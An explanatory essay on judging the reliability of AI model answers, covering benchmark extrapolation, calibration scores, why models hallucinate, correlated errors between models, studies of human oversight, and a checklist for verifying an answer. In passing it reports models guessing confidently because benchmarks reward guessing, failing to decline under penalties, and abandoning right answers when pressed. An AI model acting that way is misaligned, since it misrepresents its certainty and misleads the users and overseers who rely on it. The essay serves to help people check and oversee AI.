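The model scores 91.5% on a test in which nine-tenths of the cases are familiar. If half the cases in actual use are unfamiliar, the same model is right only 77.5% of the time, so its error rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5%.

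The test can also favour the wrong model. A rival that is right on 88% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases would score below the first model's 91.5% on the test, but would make only about half as many errors in use. The two models do equally well when 80% of cases are familiar. A buyer therefore needs separate scores for different kinds of case, and some idea of which kinds to expect. Test questions that have leaked into the training data make the problem worse, because they are about as familiar as a case can be.

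Many users have no test results for their kind of question, so they try a few questions and extrapolate. Twenty right answers in a row can still come from a model that is wrong 14% of the time, since such a model would manage that about once in twenty attempts. This calculation also assumes that the next question is like the first twenty.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extrapolate from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model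 to predict from the text of the questions.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. For a user willing to rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a cautious user who wanted to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379, though the highest score was only 0.392. The larger models' successes led people to expect too much of them elsewhere. Llama 2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a football match but got an almost identically worded problem wrong.

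These would be reasonable inferences about a person, because someone who can do the economics can nearly always do the arithmetic. But a model can have a harder skill without an easier one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first.

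The models in that study are now old, and current ones probably no longer have many of these odd gaps. But extrapolating is a human habit, so better models won't necessarily end it. They may make it harder to correct, because when a model rarely fails, its users have few chances to learn where it does. In Epoch AI's study of real work, none of the six leading models met the standard for Epoch AI's employees, which would be hard to guess from the models' results in mathematics.

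### What a model's confidence is worth

Users could save a lot of effort if models reliably indicated which answers were doubtful. This depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score:

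Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. The human score came from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so it tells us little about people in general. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, but this alone doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, the worst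 expected score for a perfectly calibrated model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the study, scored 0.367, so it was clearly badly calibrated.

So a stated confidence of 90% can mean very different things from different models, and it may mean less on unfamiliar questions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, cites earlier work in which models' self-assessments were informative on familiar kinds of question but got worse under distribution shift. If this holds generally, a model's confidence is least useful on unfamiliar questions, where its track record is also least useful.

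### Why models guess

Pretraining doesn't obviously teach overconfidence. The next-token loss penalises confident wrong predictions most, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how even a well-calibrated model can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods.

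Consider a model that has learned what birthdays look like but not when a certain person was born. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are honest, but the software then picks one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader sees only a confident sentence. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about pretrained models:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

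The misclassification rate is the share of statements labelled wrongly when the model's own probabilities are used to separate true statements from plausible errors in an even mixture of the two. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For facts with no pattern to learn, the sorting may be hardly better than chance. The misclassification rate is then close to a half, and nearly everything the model generates about those facts will be false.

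"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, in a simplified setting, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A page number, a date in a minor biography or the title of an obscure case therefore deserves more suspicion than the capital of France, even when the model states them all in the same confident tone.

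Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. On such tests, a model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

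These rewards must be part of the explanation, but I doubt they are all of it. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, and a developer like OpenAI can choose to reward caution in training, whatever public leaderboards measure.

Their proposed remedy is to announce the cost of an error along with the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores 0, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when:

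p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties for wrong answers. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Newer models may do better, but it would be unwise to assume that telling a model "only answer if you're sure" is enough.

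### Asking a second model

Users can also ask a different model the same question. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Take two models that each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and they picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree on the right answer to 81% of questions and on a wrong one for about 0.3%, so a shared answer would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on the right answer to 85% of questions and on a wrong one for 3%, so a shared answer would be wrong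 3.4% of the time. That is still lower than either model's 10% error rate, but about eight times the rate with independent errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models. It puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, based on other research.

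Consulting more models doesn't necessarily give a more reliable answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Using one model to mark another's work has the same problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research showing that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Switching to a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two types of judge were correlated, even with more expensive versions.

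Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, and the user knows to look further.

### People checking with AI help

People should be better than a second model at checking a model's answers, because they make different mistakes from models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was safe. The correlation between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

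The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question. Without help, these groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would have scored 78.0%.

When Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each, the committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, but a 7.3-point rise on questions it got right almost offset the loss. Gemini gave a different kind of help, splitting each question into smaller ones and usually filling in the answers. With this help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

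So people's answers were more like the model's when they had the help, including where the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing the conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the change. If it did, one reason may be that people tended to follow Sonnet's preferred answer. When that answer was wrong but another of Sonnet's suggestions was right, people rarely chose the right one. On a set of questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time.

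An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the help made little difference. But if it employed these people to catch the model's mistakes, they would have caught over 40% fewer with the help.

Software also could not easily determine whether to rely on the person or the model. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Methods that used such signals to choose between the person and the model did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two. This fits an earlier meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

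More effort doesn't guarantee a better check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Records of ordinary use are more encouraging, with some large caveats. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using aggregated data from Anthropic. Something impeded the user's progress in 49.7% of conversations. When users responded by challenging the model's reasoning, the outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases, one of the highest rates for any response.

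An exchange counted as "productive" here if a language model classified it as leading to clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody checked whether the final answers were true. An exchange in which a user talked Claude out of a right answer could therefore count as productive, and models sometimes do abandon right answers when asked to reconsider. An error that nobody noticed might not count as a problem.

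Shao and colleagues also found that users reworked the model's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but only 52% of those with the highest stakes, such as legal filings, while requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%. Asking for an explanation is sensible, but users who do this instead of checking the answer are still relying on the model.

### Testing a particular answer

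Checking takes time, so it helps to estimate what an error would cost. If a wrong answer costs £200 to put right, a model that is right 91.5% of the time loses its user an average of £17 per answer. At 77.5%, the average loss is £45. A £30 check that catches every error is worth paying for only at the lower accuracy, so the decision to check depends heavily on whether the case is a familiar one.

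Suppose a small British firm asks how much VAT, a sales tax, it can reclaim on a van that cost £4,200 including tax. The model answers £700 and cites a rule. The firm could run all of the following tests in an afternoon, and some in less than a minute.

1. Ask what evidence would show that the answer is wrong, and get it. Here it is the seller's invoice. If the van came from a private seller, the price included no VAT, so the firm can reclaim nothing. Rechecking the sum would never reveal that.

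2. Write down your own answer, or at least a rough one, before reading the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest this as something worth testing. They also point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them evidence without a verdict.

3. Recompute any figures from the original inputs. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) includes this in a procedure for human oversight of AI. At a VAT rate of 20%, the tax is one-sixth of the full price, and £4,200 divided by 6 is indeed £700. Asking the model whether it is sure is no substitute.

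4. Open the cited source and find the passage. Start with the obscure details, such as section numbers and dates, because those are the likeliest to be invented.

5. Ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer. Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and decline if the two answers conflicted, which reduced errors, though it also lost some right answers. If the answers match, remember that the same model can make the same mistake twice.

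6. Change one detail that should matter and one that shouldn't. If the van came from a private seller, the answer should drop to zero, and if the van is blue, it should stay the same. This is the closest most users can get to finding out whether a model is right for the right reasons.

7. Before relying on a model as a checker, give it a copy of the work with one mistake added. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends keeping a verified version for comparison, and trying both a neutral request and an explicit request to look for errors. If the model overlooks a mistake that you planted, its approval of the original is worth very little. If it finds the mistake, you have learned only that it can catch errors of that kind.
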